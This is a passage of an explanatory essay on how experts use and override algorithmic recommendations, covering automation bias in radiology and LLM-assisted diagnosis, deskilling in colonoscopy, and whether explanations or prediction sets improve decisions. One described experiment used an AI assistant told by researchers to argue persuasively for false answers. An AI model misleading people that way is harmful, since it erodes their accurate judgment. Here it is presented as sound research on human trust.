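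Judges' overrides look much worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions where judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. As with parole, nobody sees whether a detained defendant would have missed court or been rearrested, so the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how the algorithm would have done in each judge's place. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

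The successful judges appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic events. An unusual fact about a case helps only if, like Meehl's broken leg, it predicts the outcome. A judge may also have a defensible aim that this measure leaves out, such as keeping a parent out of jail. But anyone defending the overrides on those grounds would have to explain why so many of them did no better than chance at predicting misconduct.

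Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override software's stocking decisions. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining products. One plausible reason is that the software has little sales history for new products, so a merchant who talks to garages may know more, whereas the sales history of an older product already reflects most of what the merchant knows.

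Of these three studies, only the one on bail reports what share of experts improved results by overriding the tool. That figure, 10%, can't be applied to other professions because it depends on how good the tool is and how much it leaves out. The hotline staff were overriding scores calculated from wrong inputs, which is about the most favourable condition for overrides. In all three settings, experts' private knowledge was most useful where the system's data were sparse or wrong.

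### Telling useful overrides from costly ones

A club could separate the three causes by changing one thing at a time. To test for discounting, it could show coaches the same predicted time, such as 3:20, with different labels, as Logg and colleagues did. Coaches who give the prediction little weight whether it comes from the tool or from a respected colleague are discounting advice in general. To test for loss of faith, the club could track how often coaches override the tool after it makes a large error. If heat caused the error, overriding the tool more often in hot races would be sensible, but doing so in every race would suggest that the coach had overreacted.

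Coaches' private knowledge is easier to test if they write down their reason for overriding the tool before the race. The club can then give that reason to another coach who doesn't know the runner. If that coach's predictions improve on the tool's, the reason contained useful information. The club could also recreate the Allegheny County accident by deliberately putting errors into predictions for old races whose results it knows. If coaches override the faulty predictions no more often than the sound ones, they aren't detecting the errors.

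None of these tests shows whether overrides improve results, because that requires knowing how the recommendation would have done. This is easy for a simple forecast, because a race result doesn't depend much on who predicted it. If the question is whether a runner will beat 3:30, an override is right exactly when the tool is wrong, so overrides have to be right more than half the time to improve accuracy. For a decision that changes the outcome, the cleanest test is to choose some proposed overrides at random and follow the recommendation instead. A retailer can do this with brake pads, but a child-welfare office can't reasonably do it when its staff believe a child is in danger.

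The 50% threshold is also right only if both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as ordering an unnecessary biopsy, a doctor should override a recommendation against biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 10%. Most of those overrides will be wrong, so a hospital that judged overrides only by how often they were right would discourage a sound policy.

It is hard to judge one coach's overrides because there are so few of them. If a coach's overrides are right 60% of the time, it takes about 194 of them to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from 50%, which would take 39 years at five overrides a year. Forty coaches could make that many in a single year, but the pooled result could be misleading if coaches differ as much as the judges did. Suppose one coach in ten is right in 65% of overrides and the rest in 45%. The pooled rate would be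 47%, and a club that banned overrides for that reason would also stop the coaches whose overrides were helping.

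## When experts accept wrong recommendations

Many experts follow a tool's recommendations even when they are wrong and nobody requires them to. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. Over-reliance is broader because it includes cases where the expert had already made the same mistake as the tool. The coach Ana usually had when she accepted a wrong recommendation.

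Automation bias produces two kinds of error. Suppose a tool warns a coach about runners who are likely to get injured. If the coach rests a healthy runner because the tool flagged her, that is an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong prompt. An error of omission occurs if the coach lets a limping runner train because the tool didn't flag him. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because the coach never disagreed with the tool, so a log of overrides would contain nothing unusual.

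When an algorithm misses something, experts who use it can miss many problems they would otherwise find. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without an AI's prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose images on which the AI made many errors.

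The harm depends on how often the system misses a cancer. If an AI flags 90 of every 100 cancers, a fall in readers' detection rate from 71% to 39% on the other ten means about three more missed cancers. Readers would still find more cancers overall if the prompts helped them find more than three extra among the 90.

### Radiologists at three levels of experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested whether expertise protects people from accepting wrong advice. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next for a patient. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

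| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions misled the most experienced radiologists less, but their accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points, compared with 60 for the least experienced. When the suggestions were right, the three experience groups scored almost the same, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases wouldn't find out which of them can cope with the system's mistakes.

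These drops overstate the harm done by wrong advice, because every mammogram came with a suggestion and the radiologists' unaided accuracy is unknown. If inexperienced radiologists would have scored 50% unaided, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 30 points, and the other 30 points of the drop came from the help that correct suggestions gave them.

The readers also had some reason to trust the system. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and it was right 70% of the time after that. An AI with 70% accuracy has only about a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right, so anyone who noticed the streak could reasonably conclude that this one was much more accurate. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten.

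In another experiment, the AI's errors did not seem to affect the most experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers correctly rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on the most experienced group. Still, the mammogram study does not show that experts always give way to wrong recommendations.

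### Doctors trained to use AI

Long experience in a specialty doesn't necessarily teach a doctor how AI fails. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources.

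The researchers randomly divided the doctors into two groups of 22. One group got ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the trial's advance registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the doctors being tested earned points for listing plausible diagnoses, giving evidence for and against each, choosing the most likely one and proposing next steps.

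| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors didn't lower reasoning scores in the three cases with sound advice, the average drop in the three cases with errors was about 28 points. If the errors also had no effect on the 30% of doctors who didn't consult ChatGPT, the average drop among those who did was about 40 points. The true figure could be lower, because a doctor who spotted one error might have rejected good advice in another case.

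The trial shows that wrong recommendations still misled these doctors despite their training. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the 14 points may reflect help the second group missed rather than harm from following the errors.

The results also don't show how much harm a present-day system would do. GPT-4o is an old model, and no doctor would knowingly use one that made serious errors in half of cases. If a newer model made such errors in 5% of cases, and doctors reacted the same way, the average loss would be 1.4 points instead of 14. But doctors who rarely see an error have less reason to check, so they might catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

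Planted errors may also differ from a model's own. A researcher can plant an error in an easy case that most doctors would get right, while a good model is more likely to fail on a hard case, where the doctor may not know the answer either. The follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests a prompt meant to make doctors check the model's advice.

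### Why people follow wrong advice

One proposed cause is anchoring, in which people start from the system's answer and adjust too little. If so, it should help for experts to record their own judgement before seeing that answer, because they would then start from their own judgement. The dermatologists in Küper's study recorded a rating first, and they abandoned only 14% of the correct ratings that the AI contradicted. But assessing skin lesions and reading mammograms are different tasks, so a proper test would use the same images and randomly vary whether experts record a judgement before or after seeing the AI's answer.

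Anchoring should also occur whether the advice comes from a person or an algorithm. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias is a general weakness in how people take advice.

Experts may also accept wrong recommendations because checking them takes effort. If so, we would expect them to search less thoroughly when they have a system's help, and to do worse when they are busy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when an AI was marking growths in the bowel. But the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues took about as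 long to read an X-ray with the AI as without it.

Experts may also accept wrong recommendations because they and the system's designers each count on the other to catch mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography study in which doctors detected less when they merely expected AI support, but doctors saving effort would explain that result equally well. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give some doctors more time per image, which should help if they are saving effort. They could tell others that nobody else will check their work, which should help if those doctors are relying on someone else to catch mistakes. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias.

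Some people follow wrong advice for a good reason. If a system is more accurate than a trainee, and the trainee can't tell which of its suggestions are wrong, the trainee does best to accept them all. To show bias, researchers therefore need evidence that the trainee ignored information that should have changed the decision.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained each change they made after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, their reasons were split fairly evenly between noticing something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Trainees who noticed an overlooked finding had looked at the image again, but those who only became more confident may not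 have.

### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) tested in four experiments whether people stop following a system that keeps making mistakes. The participants were non-experts: psychology undergraduates in the first three experiments and people recruited online in the fourth.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. On average, the students in the first experiment got 49% right, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and answered them again. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for and instructed it to be as persuasive as possible, even when that answer was false. On the first four questions, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong,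 depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. An assistant that had been right on all four earlier questions persuaded them on the fifth 95% of the time, compared with 61% for one that had been wrong on all four. In the second experiment, participants were not told the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

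Participants in those two experiments were unsure of their answer to the fifth question, which made them easy to persuade. The third experiment was a harder test because the assistant argued for the wrong answer to the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The researchers also randomly assigned feedback and gave some participants a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The table shows how often participants gave up their correct answer.

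| Form of advice and record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Feedback made people wary of the bad assistant, but it also made them more willing to follow the good one when it was finally wrong. They had learned how accurate the assistant had been, which isn't the same as learning to spot its mistakes. Without feedback, the difference between the two assistants (38% and 48%) was small enough that it could be due to chance.

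Conversation changed people's minds much more than a bare answer did. Anchoring can't easily explain this, because everyone had already recorded an answer and both forms of advice included the same alternative. The arguments must have mattered, so explanations can make wrong advice more dangerous.

Participants without feedback could sometimes tell when the assistant was wrong. On the first four questions, where they felt confident, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it didn't. But after resisting one false argument, they were no more suspicious of the next. An expert with more knowledge might resist more false arguments and still fail to notice that the system is unreliable.

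Trust seems to start high and fall when people see errors. In the fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, an AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first.

The study's assistant was a harsh test because it was designed to mislead people, unlike an ordinary recommender. But participants who received feedback had an unusual advantage because they learned the right answer immediately, whereas a marathon coach waits weeks and many professionals never find out.

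### Losing skill over time

Automation bias affects decisions experts make with a system's advice, but relying on the system can also weaken their ability to decide without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines this deskilling as the loss of existing clinical skills because automation has reduced independent practice. A coach who has used a pacing tool for five years may set poor paces when it stops working, even if all its recommendations were good.

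Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish clinics that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

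The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The mix of patients may have changed, however. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, which let the clinics see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been waiting may have had less urgent symptoms and fewer adenomas. The researchers could only partly adjust for this because the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

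The colonoscopies with AI give another reason to doubt that using AI made doctors worse. Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of them, fewer than they had found without AI a few months earlier. An earlier trial found that this AI raises detection by a relative 20% or so. If that was true here, the same patients would have had a detection rate of about 21% without AI, close to the 22.4% that doctors actually achieved without it. A change in patients could therefore explain the whole decline. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that AI looked good in earlier trials partly because it had made doctors worse at working without it.

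Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest, which would also happen if those initial rates had been high partly by luck. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. If doctors had started withdrawing it faster, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill.

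Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be a change of habit, which may be much easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between doctors,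 their final rate was about the same as their first.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after doctors had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days, so a temporary lapse in attention could have appeared in one study but not the other. The AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more growths. If they largely ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it. Their results are compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

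Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI didn't decline after they began using it. But doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide some decline.

A better test would randomly choose which doctors get the AI and compare both groups' unaided colonoscopies over the same months, so that a suspended screening programme would affect both groups equally. Detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22% would take about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each group, plus somewhat more to account for differences between doctors in how many adenomas they find.

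## Whether explanations improve decisions

Jones and colleagues found that an assistant's arguments made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Designers nevertheless often add explanations of why a system gave its recommendation, hoping to help experts reject bad advice. An explanation that helps experts tell right recommendations from wrong ones should improve their decisions. One that only makes the system more convincing will help when the system is better than the expert and do harm when the system is worse.

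### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a tool predicts that a runner will finish a marathon in 3:20. It could explain this to the coach in several ways.

| Kind of explanation | What the coach might see |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution (which inputs mattered) | The average runner takes 3:50. This runner's recent half-marathon takes off 22 minutes, high weekly distance takes off 10, and a missed week adds 2. |
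| Similar past cases | Three runners with similar training finished in 3:17, 3:20 and 3:23. |
| Counterfactual (what would alter the output) | If the half-marathon had taken 1:40 instead of 1:35, the prediction would be 3:30. |
| Written rationale | The half-marathon shows good speed, and the runner has trained enough to sustain it. |

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, treats feature attributions, similar cases and counterfactuals as the most common kinds of explanation in decision support. For an image, a feature attribution is often a heatmap, which colours the areas that most affected the output.

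A counterfactual describes how the tool's prediction would change if its inputs were different. The tool might predict 3:17 for someone who ran ten more kilometres a week, but that doesn't mean the extra distance would make this runner three minutes faster, and it might injure her.

### Why explanations might calibrate trust

Now suppose the tool predicts 2:50, and the feature attribution shows that this is mostly because of a half-marathon in 1:20. The coach knows that the runner covered that distance on a bicycle and forgot to change the setting on her watch, so he rejects the prediction. The explanation works here because four things are true:

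- It reflects how the tool reached its prediction.
- The coach reads it.
- It looks different from the explanation of a sound prediction.
- The coach notices the difference and acts on it.

Many explanations only approximate the system's reasoning. A common method called LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained, and shows which inputs the simple model used. A language model's rationale may sound plausible but have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

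The main problem doesn't seem to be that explanations are approximate, though. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, cites research that found no significant difference in people's decisions between approximate explanations and models simple enough to read directly. An accurate explanation of a system's bad reasoning can help an engineer debug it, but a coach advising one runner may not see that the reasoning is bad.

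Experts seem to look at explanations. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with advice from GPT-4. The trained tutors averaged 5.9 seconds per case when they saw only the advice, 10.3 seconds when they also saw a written rationale, and 11.1 seconds when the system instead highlighted the words it classified as good praise. But the highlights did not significantly affect how often participants accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice.

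A more serious problem is that the explanation of a wrong recommendation often looks reasonable. A heatmap may highlight the same shadow on a lung whether the system has correctly identified pneumonia or mistaken fluid for it. If a runner has a fever that isn't in the log, the tool will give the same explanation as it would for a healthy runner. At best, the coach may notice that the explanation includes nothing about health and realise that the recommendation doesn't account for the fever.

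Even an informative explanation may not improve accuracy much. Suppose a tool predicts whether each of 100 runners will beat 3:30, and is right about 80 of them. Its explanation looks odd in ten of the 20 wrong cases, but also in eight of the 80 right ones. A coach who overrides all 18 of these predictions and accepts the rest gets 82 right, only two more than the tool. If the explanation looked odd in only six of the wrong cases, the coach would get 78 right. The coach could do better by checking predictions with odd explanations more closely instead of overriding them all, but would need other information to tell which were wrong.

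### Heatmaps from biased models

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would notice explanations designed to look wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed real cases of respiratory failure. An AI model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray areas the model had used.

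The researchers deliberately trained some models to be biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and the heatmaps for such models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist reports how the models changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
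|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost, and this difference wasn't statistically significant. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

Perhaps the clinicians saw that the heatmaps were odd but didn't know what that meant. Nearly 67% of them were unaware that models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. Someone who assumes the AI is competent might take a highlighted bone as a clue they had missed. Each clinician also saw only six cases with AI predictions, which gave them little chance to learn what a normal heatmap looks like. Clinicians who got feedback after each case might learn to recognise an odd heatmap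 as a warning.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, cites two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice reduced clinicians' trust in the AI. Designers want explanations to have this effect, but lower trust doesn't by itself show that the clinicians made better decisions.

### The average effect across experiments

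Many experiments on explanations have used systems much more accurate than the participants. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that participants may then improve just by trusting the system blindly. Later experiments, including those by Bansal and colleagues (2021), used systems about as accurate as the people they advised. Haag notes that explanations made Bansal's participants more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was right.

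Haag then pooled the results of 27 articles, three times as many as an earlier meta-analysis. Haag compared explained advice to no support (4,589 participants) and to unexplained advice (7,706 participants). The differences are measured in standard deviations, which show the size of an effect relative to the ordinary variation between people. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, one standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points of accuracy. The last column below uses that figure to give a rough sense of scale.

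| Comparison | Effect (standard deviations) | Rough equivalent in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice and no support | 0.52 | 6 points |
| Explained and unexplained advice, all studies | 0.09 | 1 point |
| Explained and unexplained advice, low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.6 points |
| Explained and unexplained advice, some concerns about bias | 0.11 | 1.3 points |
| Explained and unexplained advice, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 3.2 points |

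Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice itself. The effect of adding explanations was also largest in the least reliable studies. Haag rated studies as having a higher risk of bias for problems such as not explaining how they assigned participants to groups, or excluding many participants from the analysis. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the effect of explanations was too small to distinguish from zero. Leaving out just the four studies with a high risk of bias lowers the overall effect from 0.09 to 0.07, which is no longer statistically significant.

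The kind of explanation made no clear difference either. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance. But the 95% interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so the analysis doesn't show that all the kinds work equally well. Haag suggests that the benefit depends on how well an explanation fits the task. A counterfactual might help a coach exploring how the tool works but slow down one who needs a quick yes or no.

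The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about experts because it included tasks that few people do professionally, such as judging whether a beer review was positive or whether a meal contained more than a certain amount of fat. It also covered only decisions that researchers could score as right or wrong, so it can't show whether explanations help a coach choose a pace or learn from the tool over several seasons.

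### Experiments on clinicians

Results for clinicians are mixed too. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of performance, of which five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse. Small studies can easily miss an effect of one or two percentage points, so the six null results don't rule out a modest benefit.

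*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports one of the better results. The 76 dermatologists' average accuracy, giving equal weight to melanomas and harmless lesions, was 79.9% when they saw only an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists scored better, 20 scored worse and 22 scored the same. Each dermatologist worked under both conditions, so if the explanations came second, practice might account for some of the gain.

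Neurosurgeons gained less from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 of them read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a heatmap was added to explain the prediction. The increase from adding the heatmap wasn't statistically significant.

A 2022 experiment compared two kinds of explanation. In it, 220 US physicians (132 radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine) each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right about six of them. Some physicians saw a "local" explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the advice. Others saw a "global" explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested condition, which showed how the AI recognised that condition in general.

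When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical X-rays. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The boxes also saved about four seconds per case. But physicians who saw them followed the advice faster whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that they checked it less.

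Even if the boxes do worsen results when the advice is wrong, they would give better results overall than the typical X-rays for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. That is a good reason to choose boxes over typical X-rays, but it doesn't show that boxes are better than no explanation, because every physician saw one of the two kinds of explanation. Three radiologists prepared the explanations by hand, and a real system might produce less helpful ones.

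The physicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness and their confidence in their diagnoses didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so neither would have shown which kind worked better.

### More convincing or more informative

Written rationales had a less favourable effect on the trained tutors studied by Chen and colleagues. With the advice alone, the tutors made the wrong decision in 20.6% of cases where the AI was right and 66.0% of cases where it was wrong. With rationales, they did so in 15.6% and 75.0%. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, the rationales raised the tutors' overall accuracy by 4.0 percentage points through right advice and lowered it by 1.8 points through wrong advice.

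The net gain of 2.2 points depends on the AI's accuracy. If the tutors reacted the same way to a system that was right less than 64% of the time, rationales would lower their accuracy. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of rationales on accuracy overall, and the tutors would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows a similar pattern among 240 lay people with some experience of buying or judging used cars, who judged whether asking prices were reasonable. The researchers counted every correct final decision as appropriate reliance. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw one overall recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they also saw separate assessments of the car's photographs and specifications. The advice was right 75% of the time, and the gains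 came from participants following it more often, not from spotting its errors.

The separate assessments had a clearer drawback. When the assessments agreed, showing them led participants to follow more of the right advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but override less of the wrong advice (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed.

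Both assessments also came from the same language model, so they could share mistakes, as a coach and a tool can when both rely on the same half-marathon result.

Showing participants conflicting assessments didn't change their decisions. Each explanation supported only its own assessment, and none addressed what the disagreement meant or which assessment to believe. Giving arguments for and against several options might help more, but it would also change what the expert has to decide.

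### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. On this view, over-reliance is partly a choice, and an explanation should reduce it by making checking easier. Suppose a tool is wrong 20% of the time, and a coach considers a mistake as bad as losing 30 minutes of work. If checking always finds the mistake, it saves an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes per case, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. An explanation that cuts the time from ten minutes to two would therefore make checking worthwhile, but one that takes ten minutes to understand would not.

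Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, participants accepted wrong answers about as often with explanations as without. In harder mazes, where working out the answer alone took more effort, explanations reduced over-reliance. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when participants earned more for a correct answer.

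These studies are strong evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but mazes are unusually well suited to showing this. Finding the way out may mean trying many dead ends, while checking a marked path only means following it to see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match.

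Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only so far as it lets the person verify the answer. They list 29 tasks from earlier research. In 24 of them, the explanation didn't allow verification, and in 21 of those, people and the system together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three they did do better, but so did people who saw only the system's advice and its confidence. In all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, people and the system together did better than either alone.

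The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. The five successes also came from mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers. The failures include professional tasks such as deciding how to treat sepsis or whether to detain a defendant before trial. For many such decisions, no explanation can prove that the recommendation is right.

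Experts can sometimes verify part of a recommendation. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used AI to help judge how far a cancer had spread. Interviews suggested that one kind of explanation helped them check individual lesions but not how the AI got from those lesions to the cancer's stage. They most trusted a different kind, which resembled clinical reasoning but took more mental effort. That trust may be misplaced, because familiar reasoning can still lead to the wrong stage.

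Information about the situation may help people more than an explanation of the recommendation. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, analysed data from 180 online participants who planned landing trajectories with a recommender. Some saw a one-sentence explanation of its choice, while others saw relevant information about the situation. Both groups agreed with the recommender about equally often, but those given information about the situation were less likely to over-rely on the recommender and better at identifying the conditions in which it made mistakes. The researchers reused some groups from earlier experiments, so this comparison is less reliable than a fully randomized one.

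A coach can ask the tool to show the races and training sessions behind its prediction. An error such as a bicycle ride recorded as a half-marathon takes about a minute to spot. But even if all the records are correct, the coach can't use the explanation to verify before race day that the runner will finish in 3:20.

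## Showing alternatives instead of one answer

A coach who can't verify a predicted time of 3:20 before race day might still plan better after seeing what else could happen. An alternatives display shows answers or courses of action besides the top one. It can take several forms, and each requires the coach to do something different.

| Form | What the coach might see | What the coach has to do |
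|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Target times of 3:20, 3:25 and 3:30, best first | Decide how far down the list to look |
| Options side by side | For each target, the likely finish time and the chance of a late collapse | Weigh a faster time against a higher risk |
| What-if tool | A new prediction whenever the coach changes the pace or the weather | Think of changes worth trying |
| Second opinion | 3:20 from the tool and 3:31 from another coach | Decide whom to believe when they disagree |
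| Prediction set | Three ranges of finish times, one of which is probably right | Choose within the set or reject it |
| Evidence for and against | What the training log suggests for and against each target | Propose targets and judge the evidence |

TacticAI shows coaches alternative set-ups for corners, and fourth-down tables show them several options. An explanation gives reasons for one answer. Even a counterfactual explanation doesn't show the coach whether 3:30 would be a sensible target.

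### How a prediction set works

A prediction set is a list of answers that probably includes the right one. The less certain the prediction, the longer the list. Conformal prediction, a common way to build these sets, uses past cases to set how long each list must be.

Suppose a tool estimates each runner's probability of finishing in each of five time bands. A club wants sets of bands that include the right one 90% of the time, and it has the results of 99 past runners who weren't in the tool's training data.

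1. For each past runner, the club takes the probability that the tool gave to the band the runner actually finished in, and subtracts it from 1. This is the error score. A runner whose band had a probability of 70% scores 0.3, and one whose band had 5% scores 0.95.
2. The club sorts the 99 scores and uses the 90th smallest as its cut-off. Suppose this is 0.85.
3. For a new runner, the club works out what each band would score if it turned out to be right, and keeps the bands that score no more than 0.85. These are the bands with a probability of at least 15%.

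| Finish time | Runner A | Runner B |
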